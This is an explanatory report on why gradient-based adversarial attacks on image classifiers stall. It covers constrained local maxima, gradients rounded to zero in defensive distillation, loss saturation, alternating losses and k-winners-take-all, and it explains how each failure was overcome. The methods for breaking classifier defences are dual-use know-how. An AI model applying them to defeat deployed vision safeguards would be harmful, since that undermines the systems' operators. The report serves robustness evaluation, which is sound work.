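# Local minima and stalled optimisation in gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers

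## How a gradient attack works and what it means for one to stall

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". For most such networks, a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels can change the label, even when a person would hardly notice it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They search for these pictures both to test how well a classifier would withstand an attack and to train it to be harder to fool.

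The usual way to search for adversarial examples is a gradient-based attack. The attacker uses the gradient to calculate which small pixel changes would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, makes them, and repeats. This nearly always works against an undefended network. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, the entry for an ordinarily trained network shows 94.78% accuracy on untouched photographs and 0.0% under attack. Against other networks, some runs stall, meaning that they stop making progress while the label is still correct. There may be no adversarial example near that picture, or there may be many that the attack missed because the gradient led it the wrong way or gave it no usable direction. The difference matters because evaluators ordinarily count a failed attack in the classifier's favour.

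### Pixels, logits and the margin

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From here on, "pixel" means one of these numbers. The list is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and changing the image moves the point.

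A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the attacker may change the image, most often by capping the change to any one pixel. A common value on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under this per-pixel limit, the allowed images fill a cube of side 2ε around the original, minus any part outside the range from 0 to 1.

For each image, the network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The margin is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true class's logit. If the true class has the logit of 2 in this example, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. The network classifies the image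 correctly while the margin is negative, so the attack succeeds once the margin becomes positive.

Most training uses a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Written with logits, where y is the true class and z_j the logit of class j, it is

CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j),

or about 0.41 in the example. An attacker can try to raise cross-entropy or try to raise the margin, and the two usually rise together. They are not interchangeable, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the margin has a direct reading: if an adversarial example exists within the budget, the highest margin over all allowed images is positive. Cross-entropy offers no such guarantee. Imagine three classes and two allowed images, one with probabilities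 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the other with 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, the true class first in both. The image with the even split has the higher cross-entropy, 1.08 against 0.71, yet the network still labels it correctly, while the other image fools it. A perfect climb on cross-entropy would end at the wrong picture.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and uses that class's logit in the margin. Raising the target's logit above the true class's is then not enough, because a third class may score higher than both. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives a loss that compares the target's logit with the highest of all the others.

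### The step and the projection

Training and attacking a network both rely on differentiation, and the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that the property that makes a network trainable also makes it easy to attack. To train a network, engineers differentiate the loss with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates the objective with respect to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which contains one number per pixel: the rate at which the objective rises as that pixel's value increases.

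Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did much to make it so. One step of it reads

x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))) ].

Here x(k) is the image after k steps, L is the objective, ∇L is its input gradient and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. P projects the image back into the budget.

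The step uses only the sign of each derivative because the budget limits each pixel separately. A small change d raises the objective by roughly the inner product of ∇L and d, which is the sum over all pixels of derivative times change. If no pixel may change by more than α, this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full α in the direction of its derivative's sign, however small the derivative. If the budget instead limited the straight-line distance between the two images, the best step would be along the gradient itself. Projection onto the cube moves any pixel that has passed its limit back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, amounts to a single sign step with α equal to ε.

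Durgule (2026) used a typical set-up in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, running 20 steps of size ε/4 against networks that classify small grey pictures of clothing. A pixel needs eight such steps to cross from one limit to the other, so it has time to cross twice. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets he tried. Each run began at a random point inside the cube and was deterministic from there, so the same network, settings and starting image always give the same final image. The only source of variety in an attack of this kind is therefore a restart, meaning another run from a new random point.

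A loss curve that levels off does not by itself show that an attack has stalled, because the loss also levels off once the attack has fooled the network. Durgule found that adversarially trained networks (those trained on attacked images) had similar average loss curves even when they differed substantially in how many images they still classified correctly under attack. The step at which the predicted label first changed distinguished the networks better.

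An attack that maximises the loss can be called gradient descent because maximising a function is equivalent to minimising its negative. Both forms have the same solutions and can get stuck at the same points. Mądry and colleagues describe their update as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. Pintor and colleagues write a targeted attack as a minimisation, and obtain the untargeted one by replacing the target label with the true label and changing the sign of the loss. An attack reported as stuck in a local minimum in one paper and one reported as stuck at a local maximum in another have therefore failed in the same way. From here on, this report describes the attack as maximising the loss.

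### Local maxima and other places to stop

The gradient of a smooth loss is zero at an unconstrained local maximum, but it can be nonzero at a maximum on the boundary of the cube of allowed images. Attacks often finish with many pixels at their limits and a gradient that is still large because it points outside the cube. The size of the gradient is therefore the wrong test of whether an attack has reached a local maximum.

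A better one comes from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), under the name First-Order Stationary Condition. For an image x it is

c(x) = the largest value of ⟨z − x, ∇L(x)⟩ over all allowed images z,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. In words, c(x) is the most that any allowed move could gain if the slope at x continued unchanged. It cannot be negative, because staying put is an allowed move and gains nothing. When c(x) is zero, the gradient has no positive inner product with any allowed move, and this is what it means for x to be a constrained local maximum to first order.

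For a per-pixel budget the maximum has a closed form, which appears in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). With x₀ for the original image, and leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1,

c(x) = ε · Σ |∂L/∂x_i| − ⟨x − x₀, ∇L(x)⟩.

Every pixel contributes a non-negative amount to this difference, so c(x) is zero only if each pixel either has a zero derivative or is already at the limit its derivative points towards. If c(x) is zero and all the derivatives are non-zero, the image is a local maximum, and every sufficiently small allowed change lowers the objective. If some derivatives are zero, first derivatives alone can't show whether the image is a maximum, a saddle point or even a minimum. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) therefore adds a condition on second derivatives. The test is only local, so an image can pass it exactly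 even when another corner of the cube has a much higher margin.

Attacks also stop away from peaks, in flat regions where the gradient is zero throughout a neighbourhood. There c(x) is trivially zero, because no small move changes the function's value. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays the same. The function itself may be flat, or the computer's rounding may make it appear flat. Pintor and colleagues flag both cases with a single check for an input gradient of length zero or an error in computing it.

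A repeating cycle differs from other kinds of stall because the image keeps moving. For example, the one-variable objective −|x − 0.3| peaks at x = 0.3, where its value is 0. An attack that starts at x = 0 with a step of 0.5 moves to 0.5, where the slope is reversed, then returns to 0, and repeats these two moves for as long as it runs. The best value it reaches is −0.2. At both points c(x) is positive and neither is a local maximum; the attack misses the peak because its step is too long.

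An uninformative gradient is non-zero and easy to compute, but following it does not reliably raise the objective. This happens, for instance, when a network adds random noise to its calculations, so the gradient at one moment is a poor guide to the gradient at the next. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and flag the problem if the loss at those points differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. Gradient masking is the general name for cases where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

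Some attacks fail because they are stopped too early, not because they stall. Pintor and colleagues cite two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. The loss may still have been rising when such short runs ended. Pintor and colleagues test for this by checking whether the best loss changed by at least 1% of its whole range during the final ten steps.

### What exists and what an attack reaches

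For a given test image, classifier and budget, the adversarial set is all allowed images that the classifier gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the target class, whether or not anyone has found them. The reachable set is the part of the adversarial set that a given attack reaches from its permitted starting points.

The reachable set lies inside the adversarial set because an attack succeeds only when it finds an image that is within the budget and misclassified, which are the two conditions for belonging to the adversarial set. The adversarial set may also contain images that the attack does not reach. Both sets depend on the classifier, the original image and the budget, but the reachable set also depends on the objective, step size, number of steps and starting points. Changing these settings can therefore enlarge or empty the reachable set without changing the classifier.

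To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator attacks every image in a test collection and reports the share that the classifier still labels correctly. This share includes every image that no allowed change could make the classifier mislabel, but it also includes every image for which such a change exists and the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that the classifier would label correctly under every allowed change.

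Weakening an attack raises the upper bound it gives on a classifier's robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a standard set of attacks run with 40 steps instead of 100 and with one component left out. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the public figures. That difference is small given the computing time saved, and the paper's comparisons between models all use the same settings. Careless bookkeeping can also inflate measured accuracy. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last image of a run even when an earlier image had already fooled the classifier, so some successful attacks were recorded as failures.

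Only a proof can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy, because however many attacks fail, another might succeed. Only one entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a small network, has such a proof. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, and verification guarantees at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The trade-off is low accuracy on unmodified images, only 44.73%.

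### A two-variable example

A stall at a true local maximum does not require a large network. Let an image have two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them, as fractions of the budget, so that each runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the margin is

g = −1 + 0.5a + 0.25b + 6 max(0, −a − b − 1.5).

The first three terms describe a gently tilted plane. The last term is zero except near the bottom-left corner of the square, where a + b falls below −1.5.

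At the centre, the unaltered image, g equals −1 and the label is right. The gradient there is (0.5, 0.25). Both entries are positive, so the sign step raises a and b until both reach 1. At (1, 1) the margin has risen to −0.25, but the label has not changed. The quantity c has fallen from 0.75 to 0. Both derivatives are non-zero and both pixels are at the limits their derivatives point to, so this is a constrained local maximum. The stall was not caused by rounding, a cycle or a misleading gradient. An evaluator who stopped here would record the image as robust.

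At (−1, −1), however, the plane contributes −1.75 and the last term contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3. The margin there is +1.25, well above zero, so the image has an adversarial example. Attacks from the centre never reach it, regardless of the number or size of their steps, because the slope at the centre points the other way. The reachable set is therefore empty when the centre is the only permitted start.

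Random starts help a little. Inside the corner the gradient is (−5.5, −5.75), which leads to (−1, −1), so any run that begins there succeeds. The corner is a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5. Its area is 1/8 and the square's is 4, so a random start lands in the corner with probability 1/32. The chance that at least one of 20 restarts succeeds is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. Two evaluators who attack this image with the same code and 20 restarts each will therefore get different results about half the time.

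Following the gradient still helps here. The images that fool the classifier fill only about 0.6% of the square, while the triangle from which the attack can reach them fills about 3%, so climbing from a random point succeeds about five times as often as just testing one.

The chance that a random restart lands in the corner falls quickly as the number of pixels grows. If the plane's total tilt and the depth of the corner stay the same, the last term switches on where the pixels' distances from −1 add up to less than 0.5. In n dimensions that corner fills (1/4)^n / n! of the cube, which is 1/32 for two pixels and 1/384 for three. For ten pixels it is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and an attacker would need more than two trillion restarts for an even chance of landing in it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixels if each colour value is counted as a pixel, as it is here.

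The formula in this constructed example makes the corner narrow. The example shows that an adversarial example can exist inside the budget even when an attack climbs cleanly to a true local maximum and gets the same result from a great many starting points. It does not show how often trained networks contain such corners, which has to be measured on real networks. Mądry and colleagues thought PGD was close to the best that any gradient-based attack could do, but granted that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much larger loss.

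### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Evaluators long chose their own attack settings, which made results hard to compare. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximises cross-entropy and the other a rescaled form of the margin. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image without using gradients, so it may succeed where gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences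 and stated that it was not the ultimate attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard built around AutoAttack that accepts only some defences. According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a model must in general have non-zero input gradients and must compute its answer without randomness or an optimisation loop. The maintainers argue that models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The rules exclude many of the simplest causes of a stall, but an attack on an admitted model can still get stuck at a local maximum.

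Both tools are still in regular use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists it with RobustBench and the newer AttackBench, which compares implementations of attacks. The leaderboard has had little recent activity. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on it across four tracks, none dating from later than 2024. Of these, 98 are on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget of 8/255. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the leaderboard's code in August 2025, it had last been changed in March.

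RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. The two figures agree for most models, but where the second is lower, it shows that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that exist. One CIFAR-10 network that contains a differential-equation layer falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when adversarial images made on a related network are added to the test. Another, whose activation function breaks up its gradients, falls from 18.50% to 7.40%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, one model falls from 44.78% to 42.25%.

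Which model ranks first can depend on whether models are ordered by their accuracy under AutoAttack or by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. Bunzel names a model that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10. A PGD variant adapted to that model's unusual layers lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. In April 2026 the leaderboard ranked it second, behind a network at 73.71% that no attack had yet pushed lower.

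## Defensive distillation and gradients that round to zero

Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, produced zero input gradients as a side effect of its training method. RobustBench's rules generally exclude models with such gradients. Attacks at the time almost always stalled on defensive distillation because the computer's arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero, so it looked like one of the few defences that worked.

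### Training at one temperature and running at another

The method uses a softmax with an adjustable constant T, called the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher T pulls the probabilities closer together. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe defensive distillation in four steps. Engineers first train a teacher network at a high temperature, such as 100. They run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels, so the label for a handwritten 7 might be 80% seven and 20% one. They then train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the high temperature. Finally, they set the temperature to 1 when they use the second network.

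During training, the softmax receives the logits divided by the temperature T, so the network must produce logits about T times larger than usual to reach the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At T = 1, these larger logits go into the softmax without being scaled down. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 100, but at T = 1 the leading class gets all but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the probability. The predicted label is the same at both temperatures, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

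Higher temperatures seemed to give better protection. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the original work reported attack success rates of 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

### The cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic

An untargeted attack that maximises cross-entropy uses the derivative of CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_k) with respect to each logit. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to z_j gives exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k), which is the softmax probability p_j. The term −z_y adds −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. The derivative is therefore p_y − 1 for the true class and p_j for each wrong class j.

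Together these entries are the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 in the true class's place and 0 everywhere else. For probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with the first class true, they are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The chain rule then gives the input gradient:

∇CE(x) = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y(x) + Σ p_j ∇z_j(x), summing over the wrong classes.

If all the entries are zero, the input gradient is zero too, however steeply the logits change with the pixels.

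In exact arithmetic the entries never reach zero, but neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Suppose there is only one wrong class, and its logit is lower than the true class's by g. The true class's probability, p_y, is then 1/(1 + e^−g). The next 32-bit number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so 1 + e^−g rounds to 1 once e^−g falls below 2⁻²⁴. This happens when g exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 17, and p_y − 1 is then exactly zero.

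The wrong class's probability, about e^−g, stays nonzero at larger gaps because the format can store very small numbers on their own. The smallest positive number it can store is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which e^−g reaches when the gap g is 149 ln 2, or about 103. Just past that gap, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and the entire gradient becomes zero.

Between the two thresholds, the gradient still points towards higher logits for the wrong classes, but the part that should lower the true class's logit is missing. With logits of 200, 100 and 0, the entries of the gradient with respect to the logits are 0, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 0. To get the input gradient, the computer multiplies these entries by derivatives from the network's layers, and a single factor of 0.01 is enough to round the remaining nonzero entry to zero.

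PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so the step fails only when the gradient is exactly zero. An attack that scales its step by the gradient fails much more easily. Pintor and colleagues re-examined TWS, a detector-based defence whose published evaluation had used PGD without the sign function. The gradients were too small for the attack to make progress, and robust accuracy was 77%. When they restored the sign function and increased the number of steps from 50 to 100, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

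A targeted attack using cross-entropy raises log p_t for a chosen class t. The derivative of log p_t is 1 − p_t for the target's logit and −p_j for every other logit j. When the network is certain of the true class, these derivatives are +1 for the target and −1 for the true class. The gradient is therefore largest where the untargeted gradient vanishes, and it approaches zero only as p_t approaches 1, after the attack has succeeded.

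Even so, older targeted attacks also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the softmax output, whose gradient was almost always zero. The derivative of p_t contains p_t as a factor, so it becomes zero when p_t rounds to zero. If the loss uses log p_t, two programs can implement it and get different results. A program that rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm has to divide zero by zero to compute the gradient, while one that computes log p_t directly from the logits avoids this problem.

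### Breaking the defence through the logits

Carlini and Wagner bypassed the softmax. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that also minimises

max(0, highest logit among the other classes − target's logit),

which reaches zero when the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others. There are no exponentials in this expression, so large logits make its gradient larger instead of rounding it away.

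The attack succeeded on 100% of the images for distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because it accepts a change of any size, the size of the changes matters more than the success rate. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.013 on the ordinary network and 0.023 on the distilled one, which is still within the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031. On MNIST the average rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. Across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average straight-line distance to an adversarial example.

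Carlini and Wagner note that an older cross-entropy attack also works if the attacker divides the distilled network's logits by T before the softmax. This is good evidence that rounding caused the stall, because the division doesn't change the network's weights or predicted labels.

Rounding does not explain every failure, though. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. It is a weak attack in general, and on their undefended MNIST network it reached a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of images.

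Another attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels at a time. One version already works from the logits, but it failed because it gives every logit equal weight. It rejects a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the network would still not predict that class. Distillation enlarges all differences between logits, including these irrelevant ones.

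Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a set margin, then tested them on the distilled network. With a margin of 40, all of them transferred. A margin of about 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Pintor and colleagues later tested a distilled MNIST network on 100 images under a fixed per-pixel budget, which their main text gives as 0.5 and their appendix as 0.3. The original evaluation, 50 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, left robust accuracy at 95%. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, left it at 99% on the same loss, because adjusting the step size does not help when the gradient gives no direction. With a loss computed from the logits, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy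 to 0% and the original attack reduced it to 1%.

Pintor and colleagues measured how much the loss varied at random points close to each image, and on the distilled network the average variation was zero to five decimal places. Their convergence check did not detect the stall, because it could not distinguish a loss that never changed from one that had risen and levelled off. Only their checks for a zero gradient and for failure with an unlimited budget detected it.

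### The difference of logits ratio and where it saturates

The loss that took the distilled network to 0% was the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein introduced with AutoAttack. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = (highest wrong-class logit − z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where π1 and π3 are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, DLR is −0.5. For logits of 200, 100 and 0 it is still −0.5, although the margin has gone from −1 to −100. Distillation can therefore enlarge the logits as much as it likes without affecting DLR.

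Other defences cause problems for DLR that cross-entropy avoids. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the defences that Pintor and colleagues tested, each on 100 images. The last column gives the accuracy after they repaired the published attack.

| Defence | Published attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
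| TWS | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Deep Neural Rejection adds an extra class for suspicious images. Its scores come from support vector machines that compare an image's internal features with those of training examples. Far from the training data, all the scores fall to similar low values. Pintor and colleagues found that the denominator of the DLR loss then becomes extremely small and the loss saturates.

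A simplified case shows how nearly equal scores can do this. If all the wrong classes have the same score, the second- and third-highest scores are equal, and DLR is −1 however far ahead the true class is. Lowering the true class's score shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, so DLR doesn't change. Cross-entropy, by contrast, rises as the true class's lead shrinks.

DLR failed on TWS because the attack could not get past the defence's rejection of suspicious images. Distillation would have seemed almost unbreakable in an evaluation that used only cross-entropy, and TWS would have seemed at least two-thirds as robust as that if only DLR had been used.

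### Imbalanced gradients and alternating losses

The plain margin needs neither a softmax nor a division, but one term of its gradient can be much larger than the other. The gradient is ∇z_max − ∇z_y, where z_max is the highest wrong-class logit and z_y is the true-class logit. Ma and colleagues called such cases imbalanced gradients. The larger term sets the direction almost by itself. For example, an attack might keep lowering z_y until it levels off, and end up where no wrong-class logit can rise enough to overtake it.

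*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos) describes the remedy that Ma and colleagues proposed. The attack uses only one of the margin's two terms for the first half of its steps, then switches to the full margin. On the next restart, it begins with the other term.

Antoniou and colleagues also use a small synthetic example to show how a single loss can fail. An input has two numbers, u and v, and a linear classifier gives three classes the logits

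z₁ = 0.3u − 0.3v, z₂ = u − 0.01v, z₃ = −0.25u + 0.75v.

Class 1 is the true class, and the attack may move the input a straight-line distance of up to 0.4. The starting point printed in the paper, (−0.45, −0.8), is 0.50 from the nearest wrong class, so no attack could succeed from there. The example does work as intended if the attack starts at (−0.3, −0.55).

At that point, class 2 is the runner-up. It trails class 1 by 0.370 and can make up at most 0.303 within the budget. Class 3 trails by 0.413 but can make up as much as 0.474. Of the two wrong classes, only the runner-up affects the margin's gradient, so the attack moves towards class 2 and stops at the edge of the budget with a margin of −0.066. Cross-entropy raises both wrong classes at once and, with the paper's step size of twice the budget, reaches class 3 on the third step. Rounding does not cause this stall. The stopping point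 is a true constrained local maximum of the margin but not of cross-entropy, so an attack that changes loss there can still succeed.

The gains on trained networks are smaller but consistent. Antoniou and colleagues attacked 25 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran 50 steps on cross-entropy, then 50 on the margin loss. This gave lower robust accuracy on every model than 100 steps on either loss alone. The average difference on the 15 CIFAR-10 models was 1.05 percentage points.

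Much of that gain comes from trying two losses. Antoniou and colleagues also ran the two 50-step attacks separately and counted an image as fooled if either succeeded. By their figures, this achieves about 0.77 of the 1.05 points. The rest comes from starting the second attack where the first one stopped. Alternating the margin with DLR gained almost nothing, which they attribute to the similarity of the two formulas.

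Neither the cross-entropy loss nor the margin loss was better on every model. On one CIFAR-10 model, attacking with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 66.67%, while the margin loss reduced it to 60.40%. On another, cross-entropy did better, reducing accuracy to 46.28% compared with 47.44% for the margin loss.

### Margins in probability and corrections for rounding

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, wanted a single attack cheap enough to run on a million images. They defined the margin in probabilities instead of logits, as p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. Its gradient is

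p_y · (gradient of untargeted cross-entropy) + p_max · (gradient of log p_max).

The weights change as the attack progresses. While the true class is well ahead, the loss behaves mostly like untargeted cross-entropy and pushes towards several wrong classes at once. As the leading wrong class catches up, more of the weight shifts to it.

Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 adversarially trained models. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The gain was largest on ImageNet, at 1.22 points on average. They then used the loss in a two-stage attack modelled on the one by Ma and colleagues. This attack came close to AutoAttack's results on most models in about 3% of the running time.

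The probability margin would not have helped against defensive distillation. If p_y rounds to 1 and p_max to 0, untargeted cross-entropy has a zero gradient and the other term has zero weight, so the whole gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner had already tried a targeted version of this loss on an ordinary MNIST network. With random targets, it succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range, while the logit version succeeded on all images. The loss probably does better in the newer tests because adversarially trained networks tend to make less confident predictions and because the newer attack takes sign steps.

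Xie and colleagues also report results for MIFPE, a loss designed to minimise the impact of floating-point errors. With plain PGD, MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. On the other, an ImageNet model, it was much weaker, leaving 62.53% robust accuracy against 59.20% for the probability margin. A good deal of the full two-stage attack's advantage therefore comes from its stages as well as its loss.

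*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) examines errors in the cross-entropy gradient for targeted and untargeted attacks, both before and after they succeed. Yu identifies rounding and underflow, in which a number becomes too small to store, as the main sources of error. Yu's new loss, T-MIFPE, includes a scaling factor chosen to keep the error small, which is similar to dividing a distilled network's logits by T. Yu reports stronger attacks with T-MIFPE than with the cross-entropy, margin, DLR or original MIFPE losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

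Combining attacks still finds images that individual attacks miss. When Xie and colleagues added 16 other attacks to their own, robust accuracy fell below AutoAttack's figure on each of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, by 0.99 percentage points on one and at most 0.18 on the others.

### The same adversarial set with and without a gradient

A stall caused by rounding gives no information about the adversarial set. Multiplying any classifier's logits by 1,024, a power of two, causes no rounding in itself and leaves every image's label unchanged, so the adversarial set for every image and budget is also unchanged. But wherever the true class originally led all the others by more than about 0.1, it now leads by more than 104. The untargeted cross-entropy gradient there is zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so an attack that starts there never moves.

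The attack stalls whether the original classifier was easy to fool or proven robust, so an evaluator can't use the stall to tell which it was. Multiplying the logits by 1,024 can prevent the attack from reaching any adversarial examples, even though they all still exist. Dividing the logits by 1,024 lets the attack reach the same examples as before.

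## k-winners-take-all, logit pairing and irregular loss surfaces

Floating-point rounding can erase the useful gradient of a distilled network. In other networks the computed gradient is correct, but the attack still stalls because the loss is discontinuous or has many low local maxima. The k-winners-take-all defence makes the loss discontinuous on purpose. Logit pairing, a training penalty that appeared to make networks robust, produced many low local maxima.

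### Keeping only the largest activations

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies an activation function to them and passes the results to the next layer. The most common activation function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest numbers in the layer and sets the others to zero. In the main experiments, k was 10% or 20% of the layer's size. The paper aims to make adversarial examples hard to find and does not claim to remove them.

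A small example shows how k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) misleads an attack. Suppose a layer with k = 1 produces the numbers 3.00 and 2.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 5 and −4 and adds the results. The k-WTA layer keeps 3.00 and sets 2.99 to zero, so the output is 15. If a slight change to the image lowers 3.00 to 2.98, then 2.99 becomes the larger number and the output drops to −11.96, whereas the gradient implied a fall of only 0.1. ReLU causes no such jump, because its output shrinks gradually to zero as its input does.

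A k-WTA network's output is a linear function of the image as long as the same activations are among the k largest in every layer, and the gradient then predicts exactly how the output changes. When that set of activations changes, the output jumps by an amount that the gradient doesn't predict, and the jumps get larger as k gets smaller. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but their output is continuous where the pieces meet.

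Xiao and colleagues also proved that the pieces can be very small. Their theorem covers a single layer with random weights and m input values, in which a share γ of the outputs win. Let β be the squared distance between two input vectors divided by the squared length of the first, ignoring differences of scale, which do not affect the ranking of the outputs. If the layer's width is at least of the order of (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)), the two vectors very probably have different winners. A smaller change to the image is therefore enough to make the output of a wider layer jump.

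Xiao and colleagues trained the network without trouble, even though its loss can also jump when the weights change. They argue that each update changes the winners for only a few training images, so the jumps almost disappear when the loss is summed over the whole training set.

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reports the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of its attacks. With ordinary training, this was 13.1% for k-WTA and 0.0% for ReLU, and with adversarial training it was 50.7% and 43.6%. The paper also tried transfer attacks, which make adversarial images on one network and test them on another. These might have done better than direct attacks if k-WTA only hid the gradients, but they did worse.

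### Averaging over noisy copies

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke k-WTA and twelve other published defences. They considered the transfer test weak evidence, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. When they ran PGD on k-WTA for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction, over changes of at most 0.1% of the input. The margin stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels.

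The successful attack added random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies before each step. It ran for 100 steps, which required two million gradient computations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% on the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, so nearly every test image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size.

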